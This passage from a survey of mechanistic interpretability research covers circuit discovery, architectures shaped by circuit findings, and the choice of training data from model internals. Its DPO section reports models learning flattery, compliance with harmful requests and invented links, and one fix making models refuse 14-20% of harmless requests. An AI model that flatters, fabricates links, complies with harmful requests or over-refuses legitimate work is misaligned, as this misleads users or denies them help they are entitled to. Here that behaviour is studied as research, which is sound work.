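In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two common reasons why this method overlooks important components. One is saturated attention. When only one key changes, a head's attention weight on that key follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. At a score of 6, for example, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If the contrasting input lowers the score by 8, the weight falls by 0.88, but the straight-line estimate of the fall is only 0.02. The team's improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them.

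The second reason is cancellation. Suppose that when a head is patched, backups make up 2.8 of its 3 units, leaving a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the backups' response by 7%, that response cancels the head's direct effect and the estimate is about zero. AtP\* therefore repeats the estimate once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. In a 12-layer model with all the backups in one layer, blocking that layer gives 3 and blocking any other gives about 0. Blocking the head's own layer always removes the head's contribution, so the method divides by 11 instead of 12. The average is 3/11, or about 0.27, so the head is no longer overlooked.

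AtP\* doesn't solve the problem of self-repair, though, because it is designed to reproduce the result of patching. In the earlier example, where patching gives 1 and the head contributes 3, the same calculation gives (3 + 10 × 1)/11, or about 1.2. Kramár and colleagues expect their method to offset compensation by later components only "to some degree".

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the remaining error to nonlinearity in the layers after the patched component. Their correction adds a second-order term to the estimate,

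∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. If the second term is large compared with the first, the original estimate is unreliable. One head in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which had underestimated it by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. Correcting only the components flagged as unreliable achieved 97% of the improvement on this task at 28% of the cost.

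But on the same task in Pythia-410M, a small open model, the correction raised the average error for the five most important components from 22% to 47%, because the activations changed too much for a single step. Splitting the change into five steps reduced the error to 18%.

### Variation between searches

Two searches can find different circuits even when each component is scored more accurately. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small, one input at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often close to half the mean effect, and with gradient estimates it often exceeded the mean.

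Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search on 100 datasets, each drawn at random with replacement from the original examples. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. The average index across three models and three tasks was about 0.56, which is what two circuits of 100 connections each would have if they shared 72 (72/128). The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

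The choice of settings also affected which circuit was found. On one task in a small Llama model, one configuration produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with the median circuit was only 0.086. The circuits in that comparison contained at most 33 connections, so including or excluding a few borderline connections could change the index considerably.

Better scoring can remove some of this variation. The standard method, EAP-IG, scores a connection by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs and multiplying that average by the total change in activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that this can raise a connection's score because of a change that had no effect. Suppose the path between the inputs has two steps. In the first, the gradient is 4 but the activation doesn't change. In the second, the activation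 rises by 1 but the gradient is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 2 by the total change of 1 to get 2. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each step's gradient by that step's change and add the results, which gives 0. Their circuits agreed across samples at least as well as those from EAP-IG, and often better.

They also explain why a circuit's faithfulness score can be very bad on a single example. Faithfulness is a ratio whose denominator is the change in the full model's output. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.11, the circuit scores 11 when the ideal is 1, even though the two changes differ by only 0.1. A very bad score on one example may therefore be weak evidence about the circuit.

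### Several mechanisms for one task

Wu and colleagues could not remove the variation caused by wording. They found a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task, and GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between them. Méloux and colleagues had reported a much milder effect, with an average similarity index of about 0.8 between circuits from paraphrased prompts. But they did not paraphrase the agreement task, and they compared circuits averaged over many prompts, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

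Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed how averaging hides such differences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handles addition differently from recalling which object a prompt had placed in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. A search on an equal mixture of both tasks produced a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than the dedicated circuits. Most of its connections came from only one of the two dedicated circuits. High faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a circuit represents a single mechanism.

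The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

Their remedy is to compute which connections matter for each example, cluster examples with similar patterns and then find a circuit for each cluster. This method separated different tasks perfectly in all three mixtures the team tried. Within tasks, it put the variants into different clusters for all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants, compared with two when the team split the examples at random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random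 splitting. Researchers still have to choose the dataset, and in the within-task tests the team also set the number of clusters.

### Specificity

Even a stable circuit may reveal little about a task if the model uses the same components for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models and six tasks, from addition to science questions. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% by estimated importance on at least half of the task's 1,000 examples.

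They measured consistency as the average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity as the drop in a task's accuracy when they removed its own circuit, minus the average drop when they removed each of the other five tasks' circuits. They scored components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces gradients with the layer-by-layer division of responsibility that the R-lens also uses.

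| Parts of the circuit | Scoring method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

When EAP-IG was used to find circuits of heads and MLPs, removing the addition circuit would typically hurt addition about as much as removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

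The two scoring methods also produced circuits with largely different components. Their circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for heads and MLPs, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

### Reuse in compound tasks

These results complicate the question of whether models build complex skills from simpler circuits. Some evidence suggests that they do. Mondorf, Wold and Plank studied circuits for string-editing operations in *Circuit Compositions* (2024). According to Li and Subramani, similar operations had overlapping circuits, and combinations of these circuits could represent more complex operations. Li and Subramani also cite Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit shares 78% of its attention heads with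 the circuit for a task about coloured objects.

Li and Subramani object that two tasks can share components without sharing a method. Their circuits of heads and MLPs overlapped even between addition and science questions, which have no obvious steps in common. Some components may be necessary for every task. A stricter test would also combine circuits for the wrong operations and check that only the right combination reproduces the compound task.

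Reusing known parts would reduce the work of discovering circuits if researchers could assemble a compound task's circuit from those parts and then only had to verify it. Finding an overlap after mapping both circuits doesn't show this reduction, because the researchers have already done both searches. The reductions that Kramár and colleagues and Zhang and Wang measured come from faster scoring, which works just as well on a model whose circuits nobody has studied.

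Earlier findings have also helped in a less measurable way. When Wang and colleagues found heads that attended to the token after the first "John", they recognised the pattern of an induction head. They knew to look for the previous-token heads it depends on, and they already had a test to confirm the identification. But the team could not infer the heads' function from the earlier work, because these heads signalled where the repeated name had first appeared instead of copying the next token to the output.

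Knowing one model's circuits also only partly helps researchers locate circuits in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, each trained from nine random starting points. These heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their positions varied much more, even between models that differed only in their starting point. A researcher can therefore predict fairly well when such a head will form, but still has to search for it in each new model.

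## Model architectures influenced by circuit findings

A previous-token head performs a simple, predictable operation, so designers can build that operation into a model's architecture instead of relying on training to produce it. Several language-model designs since 2022 do something like this. Some of their designers credited interpretability research, but people who weren't studying circuits had also arrived at several of the same ideas.

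### Smeared keys

One example is the blended keys that Olsson and colleagues used in 2022 to test their theory of in-context learning. Each head's key at position j becomes a "smeared" key,

σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁,

where α is a number that the head learns and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1.

In the sequence "A B … A", a query for A might score 10 against A's key and 0 against any other. If σ(α) is 0.1, the position of the first A scores 0.1 × 10 = 1, and B's position scores 0.9 × 10 = 9. Because these scores differ by 8, the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, gives B about 3,000 times as much attention as the first A. Smearing doesn't affect the values, so the head copies B with a single layer, which normally takes two.

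Olsson and colleagues rate the results, including the earlier start of in-context learning in deeper models, as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms.

The experiment tested a theory, but the design's practical value is less clear. In large models the jump in in-context learning normally comes after only 1–2% of training, so bringing it forward saves little training. The saving might be larger with long contexts. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

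### Associative recall as a design test

Induction heads had more influence on architectures that try to do without attention. An attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the length of the text and its computation grows with the square of the length. A state space model (SSM) instead summarises everything it has read in a state x of fixed size. For each input u it computes a new state and an output y:

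xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ, yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ.

This takes little compute, but in 2022 such models were still clearly worse than transformers at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tested them on small artificial tasks that the work on induction heads had linked to in-context learning. In one task, associative recall, the model reads key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and must produce the matching value. Given "K 7 M 2 P 5 M", the correct answer is 2.

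A two-layer transformer scored 100%, while two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, scored 86% and 78%. Guessing would score 25%. On a second task, which asks for the token that followed a special marker earlier in the text, the state space models scored only 36% and 7%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token or to compare tokens in different places.

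Their new layer, H3, supplies both. From the input it computes queries Q, keys K and values V, as attention does, and in the simplest case its output is

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V),

where ⊙ means multiplying element by element. In the example, the layer finds the answer as follows.

1. At the position of "2", the shift SSM, which holds the last few inputs, supplies the key of the preceding token, "M".
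2. The layer multiplies this key by the value for "2", and the diagonal SSM stores the product for the rest of the text.
3. When "M" appears again, the layer multiplies its query by the stored memory, which brings out "2".

H3's shift step acts like a previous-token head, and its other two steps together act like an induction head. H3 scored 99.8% on associative recall and 100% on the induction head task.

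H3 also did better than S4D and Gated State Spaces on real text. Researchers usually report this as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. On a collection of web pages, H3 reached 21.0, compared with 24.9 for S4D, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces, and 20.6 for a transformer with about 125 million parameters.

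Fu and colleagues gave more emphasis to an H3 hybrid that kept two attention layers, because its perplexity of 19.6 beat the transformer's. But a hybrid of Gated State Spaces with two attention layers reached 19.8. H3's advantage over Gated State Spaces therefore shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2 when both had two attention layers, so most of the H3 hybrid's success can't be due to the design that the recall tasks inspired.

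H3 partly passes the causation test. The team used research on induction heads to explain why these tasks matter. But the multiplications came from linear attention, an older variant of attention that needs less compute, and associative recall is much older than language models. Neural-network researchers studied it in 1969, John Hopfield designed a network for it in 1982, and others used tasks very similar to H3's to test recurrent networks in the 2010s.

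### Recall in real text

A year later, *Zoology* (Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), a study of 17 language models, showed that passing this test meant less than it had seemed. The study compared transformers with gated convolutions, a family that includes H3 and its successor Hyena. The researchers separated out the tokens that a model could predict by recall. These were the second tokens of pairs that had already occurred in the same text but were rare in the training data, so the model was unlikely to have memorised the pairs.

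Such tokens made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between gated convolutions and attention. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. H3, at around 360 million parameters, had a perplexity of 4.81 on them, compared with 1.98 for a transformer. On all other tokens, the two were close, at 11.00 and 10.62.

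The artificial task had been too easy because it used a tiny vocabulary and had only one query, always at the end, while real text requires many recalls at varying distances. The team therefore proposed multi-query associative recall, in which the model must answer several queries in one pass and the vocabulary has thousands of tokens. Attention solved it with 64-dimensional vectors at every sequence length tested, up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions needed at least as many dimensions as the sequence had tokens to exceed 90% accuracy.

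A convolution gives each distance a fixed weight, so if a name recurs after 10 tokens in one text and after 300 in another, a filter that suits the first text is wrong for the second. Attention compares the tokens themselves, so the distance doesn't matter.

Simran Arora and colleagues confirmed this diagnosis by adding three attention layers to a simple convolutional model and restricting which tokens could use them. When only tokens that had already appeared in the text used attention, the model closed 85% of the gap on recall tokens. When randomly chosen tokens used the same layers, recall did not improve. This is good evidence that recall was the problem, because both versions used the same amount of computation.

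However, the team based this diagnosis mainly on model behaviour rather than internals. It sorted tokens by whether they repeated an earlier pair and compared losses. Circuit research helped explain why recall was worth measuring, and the researchers place their work close to what they call mechanistic design, the use of mechanistic interpretations to create new architectures.

In the same month, Albert Gu and Tri Dao released Mamba, a state space model that addresses the same weakness. H3 updates its state the same way at every position, which *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, identifies as the main remaining limitation of that generation of models. In Mamba, the matrices that control the update depend on the current token, so the model can store one token and skip another. One of Gu and Dao's tests was an induction-head task, which a Mamba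 model trained on sequences of 256 tokens still solved at a million tokens.

That is the basis for Orgad and colleagues' claim that induction heads influenced Mamba. But Gu and Dao point out that the gates of older recurrent networks are a special case of their mechanism. The induction-head task helped them check the design, but it's less clear that it gave them the idea.

### The limits of a fixed memory

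A recurrent model with a fixed-size state can recall only a limited amount. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, each value carries 13 bits, so remembering 1,000 arbitrary values takes at least 13,000 bits. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) proved a general version of this limit and measured how well different architectures use their memory. Mamba did best among existing recurrent models.

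The Based architecture splits recall between two kinds of attention. Exact attention handles precise comparisons between neighbouring tokens, over a window of as few as 64 tokens, and linear attention, which has a fixed-size state, handles long distances. Neither worked well alone. The designers trained models of about 1.3 billion parameters on the same 10 billion tokens.

| Model | Perplexity on recall tokens | Perplexity on other tokens | Accuracy at extracting facts from documents (FDA test) | Tokens generated per millisecond |
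|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.74 | 8.10 | 73.2% | 1.0 |
| Based | 1.87 | 8.26 | 24.4% | 24.3 |
| Mamba | 1.96 | 8.29 | 12.9% | 25.7 |

Across three tests that depend on recall, Based beat Mamba by an average of 6.2 points but trailed the transformer by 21.9. These gaps barely show up in perplexity because few tokens in ordinary text require recall, while every question in the document test does. Based is far faster than a transformer but has much weaker recall, and its designers used the findings about recall to decide which part of attention to keep.

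Associative recall has remained a standard test. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (September 2026) used it to study models with a fixed state.

### Short convolutions

The studies so far judged architectures mainly by their scores. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues at Stanford (2025) looked for the mechanism behind the scores. They trained small two-layer models of each architecture on 32 key-value pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192. They then changed the relevant key in each prompt, which ruined the prediction, and restored the original activation at one position between the first and second layers.

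If restoring the activation at the value's position corrects the answer, the first layer has already attached the key to its value, as in an induction circuit. If restoring it at the final query corrects the answer instead, the first layer has already looked up the answer. Attention and Based used the induction circuit. Mamba, which gave the correct answer about 90% probability at its largest size, seemed to do the whole task in one layer. H3 never got above 2%, though it was designed for an easier version of the same task.

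Mamba's success depended on a minor component, a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it. When Aryaman Arora and colleagues removed the convolution, or shrank it to cover only the current token, Mamba failed to learn the task. Covering one previous token as well was enough, which is close to what smeared keys do. The convolution also has a traceable link to the recall tasks, since H3's shift SSM can act as a short convolution and Gu and Dao built Mamba's block partly from H3's.

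Interventions inside the layer then showed that Mamba does something like induction after all. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task, the first layer's convolution moved a key's information to the position of the *next* key. In "K 7 M 2", for example, the position of "M" receives information about both "K" and "7". The rest of the layer retrieves the answer from that position.

This is a problem for the carry-over test, because a component did the work of a known circuit where the standard test for that circuit couldn't find it. The first set of interventions, made only between layers, had suggested that Mamba used no induction. To look inside a layer, the team had to move the trained weights into a different implementation of Mamba.

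Mamba can also learn recall without a short convolution. The team designed another task in which a key and its value could be several tokens apart, and Mamba learned it without the convolution, giving the right answer 93% probability. It used a two-layer induction mechanism like a transformer's. Having a short convolution doesn't guarantee success, since Hyena has one and did poorly on the original task.

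In 2025 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Alberto Alfarano turned the idea into a general-purpose component called a Canon layer, which adds a weighted sum of neighbouring tokens' vectors to each token's own. It can be inserted in transformers, linear attention or state space models. They report that it doubled models' reasoning depth on artificial tasks and raised linear attention to about the level of Mamba2. If so, part of the apparent advantage of state space models came from their short convolutions.

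It's hard to credit circuit research with this component, because others found it without knowing about induction heads. In September 2021, three months before the first description of the induction circuit, Google researchers published Primer, a transformer they had improved with an automated search for changes that made training more efficient. One of the two most important changes was a short convolution over the queries, keys and values. Around the same time, Bo Peng's RWKV, a recurrent language model, also mixed each token with the one before it. The induction circuit does give a good explanation of why such changes help.

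### Attention sinks

Another series of design changes began with attention sinks, tokens that receive much of a head's attention for no apparent purpose. In many transformers, the sink is the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it, and its value vector is usually small, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream.

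Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues showed in 2023 how much models depend on attention sinks. They were looking for ways to run models on very long texts, and to save memory they stored keys and values for only the latest 1,024 tokens. Once the first tokens had dropped out of this window, the perplexity of Meta's Llama-2-13B rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

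This happens because a head's attention weights must add up to one. If a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the sink and 0.1 on everything else, and the sink disappears, the softmax scales up the other tokens' weights tenfold. The same thing happens in many heads at once.

Keeping the sink tokens let existing models run stably on texts of 4 million tokens without retraining, up to 22 times as fast as recomputing the window for each new token. The models still couldn't use anything else that had left the window. The finding clearly led to this improvement, since there would otherwise be no reason to keep four old tokens. But Xiao and colleagues needed only to look at attention weights and remove tokens, without working out a circuit.

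Designers have since given heads other ways to do nothing. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, add a learned number b for each head to the calculation of attention weights. If sᵢ is the score of token i, its weight is

exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)).

With b = 7 and 100 tokens that all score 0, the tokens together receive 100/(1,097 + 100), or about 8% of the weight. No token receives the rest, so the head needs no sink token. In July 2023, Evan Miller, a software developer, had proposed a simpler version that adds 1 to the denominator.

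Gated attention multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token, without changing how attention weights are calculated. Numbers near 0 switch the head off. Alibaba's Qwen team compared about 30 variants in 2025 on models with up to 15 billion parameters. In one comparison, the best variant lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. Gating also cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The team then used gated attention in Qwen3-Next, released that September.

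The Qwen team attributes the gains to two effects of the gate other than removing sinks. The gate adds a nonlinear step between the value and output matrices, which otherwise act as a single matrix, and it leaves most of a head's output close to zero for any given token. The disappearance of the sinks may be a side effect, so the result doesn't show that removing them made the model better.

A 2023 study is better evidence that mechanistic research can contribute to architecture design. Engineers at Qualcomm wanted to store models at low numerical precision, which is difficult when a few activations are extremely large. They traced the large activations to attention heads that training was pushing to leave the residual stream unchanged, and designed two remedies for this, one of which was a gate on the attention output. The large activations shrank, and the models kept their accuracy at low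 precision. The explanation of what the heads were doing led directly to the change in architecture, and the results supported that explanation. The Qwen team arrived at a similar gate two years later, mostly by systematic comparison.

### The dispute over publication

If findings about circuits help designers, publishing them may speed up the development of more capable AI. Some AI safety researchers had long worried about this in theory, and H3 was an actual case. Its designers used published work on induction heads to build an architecture that could handle longer texts. Hyena's designers also thanked interpretability researchers for inspiration.

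People who worry that interpretability research will advance capabilities argue that improving capabilities is easier than making AI safe and that many more people work on it, so a general finding about how transformers work will mostly help capabilities, even if safety researchers produced it. Not all of them want the research to stop. Some suggest studying narrower questions, such as how a model represents values, because the answers would be less useful for making models stronger. Others suggest sharing sensitive results only with selected groups.

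Some critics of the worry replied that the effect had been negligible. At the time, they knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had lasted as models grew. They expected that H3 would not last either, since structure that people build into networks by hand usually loses out to simpler methods with more computing power.

Others questioned whether making capabilities easier to improve would make AI more dangerous. If there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more makes little difference, whereas a single workable safety method could matter a great deal. Secrecy would also make it harder to build an academic field, and a researcher who moves from capabilities to interpretability probably helps safety, even if some of the results have other uses.

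The first reply is less convincing now because components resembling H3's have lasted in a large commercial model, Qwen3-Next. Three-quarters of its layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, a recurrent design that includes short convolutions, and the rest use gated attention.

But publishing a finding speeds up progress only if developers would otherwise have found it later, and Google's automated search had found short convolutions before anyone published the induction circuit. This limits both how much credit interpretability deserves for these architectures and how much harm publishing its findings can have done. Attention sinks are a stronger example for those who worry about such harm, because the method for long texts depended on the finding, and developers could immediately apply that method to existing models.

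## Choosing training data from model internals

Changing a model's architecture affects everything it learns. Developers who want to change one behaviour can instead change the training examples and keep the architecture and training algorithm the same. Several groups now choose those examples by their effect on a model's features or circuits, in roughly four steps.

1. Run candidate examples through a model and measure how they act on its internal parts.
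2. Predict which behaviour or structure the examples will teach.
3. Remove some examples, give some more weight, or generate new ones.
4. Retrain the model and check the result, ideally against a model trained after the same number of random changes.

### Predicting what preference data teaches

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common post-training method that trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The pairs don't record why a response was chosen, so the model may learn anything that tends to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, such as length, emojis or flattery.

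Dolci is a public dataset from Ai2, a non-profit research institute, that includes the preference pairs used to train its Olmo 3 models. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a Goodfire study, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what DPO on Dolci's 260,000 pairs would change in a model. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on example responses from Ai2, as developers normally do before DPO. They then trained an SAE on that model and grouped the SAE's features into 814 clusters by which ones tend to fire together.

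For each pair of responses and each cluster of features, the team counted the features that fire on more than 1% of the tokens in one response but not the other. If a cluster has ten features, and six pass this threshold only in the chosen response and one only in the rejected response, the score is (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. The team then grouped pairs with similar content and compared the average score inside each group with the average outside it. Without that comparison, many features could look preferred just because chosen responses are longer.

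The team compared the model's responses before and after DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the clusters changed (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of 0.58, though many of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test was fairly lenient because it used Dolci's own prompts and measured the change with the same SAE features as the prediction. Also, if DPO works at all, the model's responses should come to share features with the chosen ones.

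Predictions of this kind don't require an SAE. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, predicted how DPO would change the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct by comparing activations on the chosen and rejected responses. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

The Goodfire method was more useful for finding specific, unexpected behaviours. It showed that Dolci rewarded compliance with some harmful requests, flattery of people who asked confused questions about physics, and links to resources on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented. It also rewarded naming the benchmark a question came from, and fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. DPO made all five behaviours more common. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the work, points out that nobody would think to write a test for that kind of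 fan fiction.

### Repairing the safety regression

Goodfire traced the harmful compliance to pairs in which the chosen response complies with a harmful request, often one presented as fiction, and the rejected response refuses. Ai2 had published the individual pairs, the checkpoints between training stages and the training recipes, so the researchers could change one component and compare the result with an official model.

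To find such pairs automatically, Bhalla and colleagues computed a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They scored every response along it and tried several fixes. The simplest was to drop the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response scored furthest above the chosen one. Another, reward shaping, keeps every pair but changes the DPO loss to

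−log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻)).

Here Δ measures how far training has already shifted the model towards the chosen response, β is a scaling constant, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose λ is −2, and a pair whose chosen response complies has s⁺ − s⁻ = −2. The extra term is then 4. At the start of training Δ is 0, so the pair's weight in the training update is σ(−4), or about 0.02, instead of the usual 0.5. A pair whose chosen response refuses, with a gap of +2, has a weight of about 0.98. Reward shaping therefore greatly reduces the effect of the bad pairs and nearly doubles that of the good ones, while filtering can only remove pairs.

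The table shows the average share of harmful responses on safety benchmarks, with each fix at the best setting the team tried. The first three models were trained on Dolci and the last on an older Ai2 dataset.

| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO after filtering | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
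| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

With either fix, average accuracy on 17 tasks, mostly reasoning and mathematics, stayed within 1.1 percentage points of ordinary DPO's. But on three of the four models, reward shaping led the model to refuse 14–20% of harmless test requests, compared with at most 7% after filtering and 2% after ordinary DPO. Part of reward shaping's advantage in the table therefore comes from refusing more requests in general, harmless ones included. Steering models along the refusal direction during training reduced harm less consistently.

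### Behaviours that filtering doesn't remove

The same methods did much worse on the narrow behaviours. After DPO, the Llama model could name a question's benchmark 25% of the time, up from 8%. The rate was 28% with the relevant cluster filtered out and 23% with reward shaping. Across 100 prompts about sensitive topics, DPO raised the number of invented links from 37 to 412. A plain text filter for web addresses reduced this to 354, while reward shaping at strengths from 0.5 to 2 left it between 403 and 429. Neither a cluster filter nor a keyword filter made much difference to the fan fiction. Bhalla and colleagues found a larger set of similar stories in the data from the earlier fine-tuning stage, so DPO may have strengthened something the model had already learned.

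Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found the same problem more widely. They fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 of Ai2's example responses and picked seven behaviours that appeared to arise at this stage. They ranked the examples with probes, other activation-based methods, influence functions and a language model judge, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. This worked for refusal, but for the other behaviours it was generally no better than removing examples at random.

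Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% of examples ranked most responsible for such wording didn't make the model use it less. Deleting every bold marker from the data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text. Training on coding problems alone still produced most of the behaviours, though not refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had given the model a general assistant character, which almost any fine-tuning brings out. If so, no small set of examples is responsible, and a better ranking won't help. Their runs were small and trained only a low-rank add-on to the model, so full-scale training might give different results.

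### Patterning

Data can also be chosen for the internal structure it produces. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start by measuring susceptibilities. A susceptibility describes how giving one example slightly more weight changes how tightly training constrains some part of the model. They estimate it by randomly varying the weights and recording how the loss on each example moves with the overall loss. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, with a row for each part and a column for each example, a small change dh in the examples' weights changes the structure by

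dμ = χ dh.

Solving dμ = χ dh for dh gives dh = χ⁺ dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. This is the smallest reweighting of the training data that should produce the desired change dμ.

They first targeted the induction circuit in a two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. The relevant direction in χ picked out tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the text. They retrained four models at each of four weights for these tokens. At weight 0, induction heads almost never formed. At weights 2 and 4, they formed sooner than at the normal weight of 1, and models at weight 4 often had three induction heads instead of one or two. The equation identified the right tokens, but a text search for repeated pairs would find mostly the same ones.

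The second experiment is stronger evidence that internals can help. Small transformers learned to recognise correctly nested parentheses from data that left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting each type of parenthesis. According to the theory behind patterning, training favours whichever solution constrains the model's weights less. If a string raises this constraint by 3 for counting and by 1 for nesting, emphasising that string in training should make the model more likely to learn to check the nesting.

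Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to identify two useful types of string, then trained 100 models on each version of the data. They tested the models on the omitted strings, which only the nesting rule classifies correctly.

- With the original data, average accuracy was 31%.
- With extra strings that were correctly nested except for two surplus closing parentheses at the end, it was 0.4%, and all 100 models had learned to count.
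- With extra strings that had almost equal counts, it was 50%.

Both rules give every training string the same label, so Wang and Murfet couldn't have used the models' answers on those strings to choose which ones to add. Their theory was only partly right. They expected the almost-equal strings to make counting more constrained, but the strings mainly made nesting less constrained. The method also needed trained models that already used each solution, which developers of a large model may not have.

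### Filling gaps with generated data

Filtering and reweighting can't add what a dataset lacks, but SAE features are one way to look for gaps. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a greedy method that picks instruction-tuning examples to cover as many features as possible. If one example activates features 1, 2 and 3, another activates 1 and 2, and a third activates only 4, the method picks the first and third. It was meant to improve on #INSTAG, which labels each example with the user's intentions and could not select 5,000 examples because it ran out of ones that added a new label.

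*Less is Enough* (2026) generates examples for relevant features that the dataset doesn't activate. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies this to safety training. A judge model rates features by their relevance to safety, a generator writes examples for the relevant features that the dataset covers poorly, and the pipeline keeps only examples that activate the intended features.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, used circuits instead. They scored science questions from the SciQ dataset on how easily a model learns them, how challenging they are, and how well their gradients match the training goal. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they looked for the 250 connections that mattered most on high-scoring and on low-scoring questions. Removing these connections destroyed the scores, while removing random ones did far less damage. That doesn't show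 the circuits are specific to the scores, because removing any important connections might have the same effect. The circuits for high-scoring and low-scoring questions also shared much of their structure in the earliest and latest layers.

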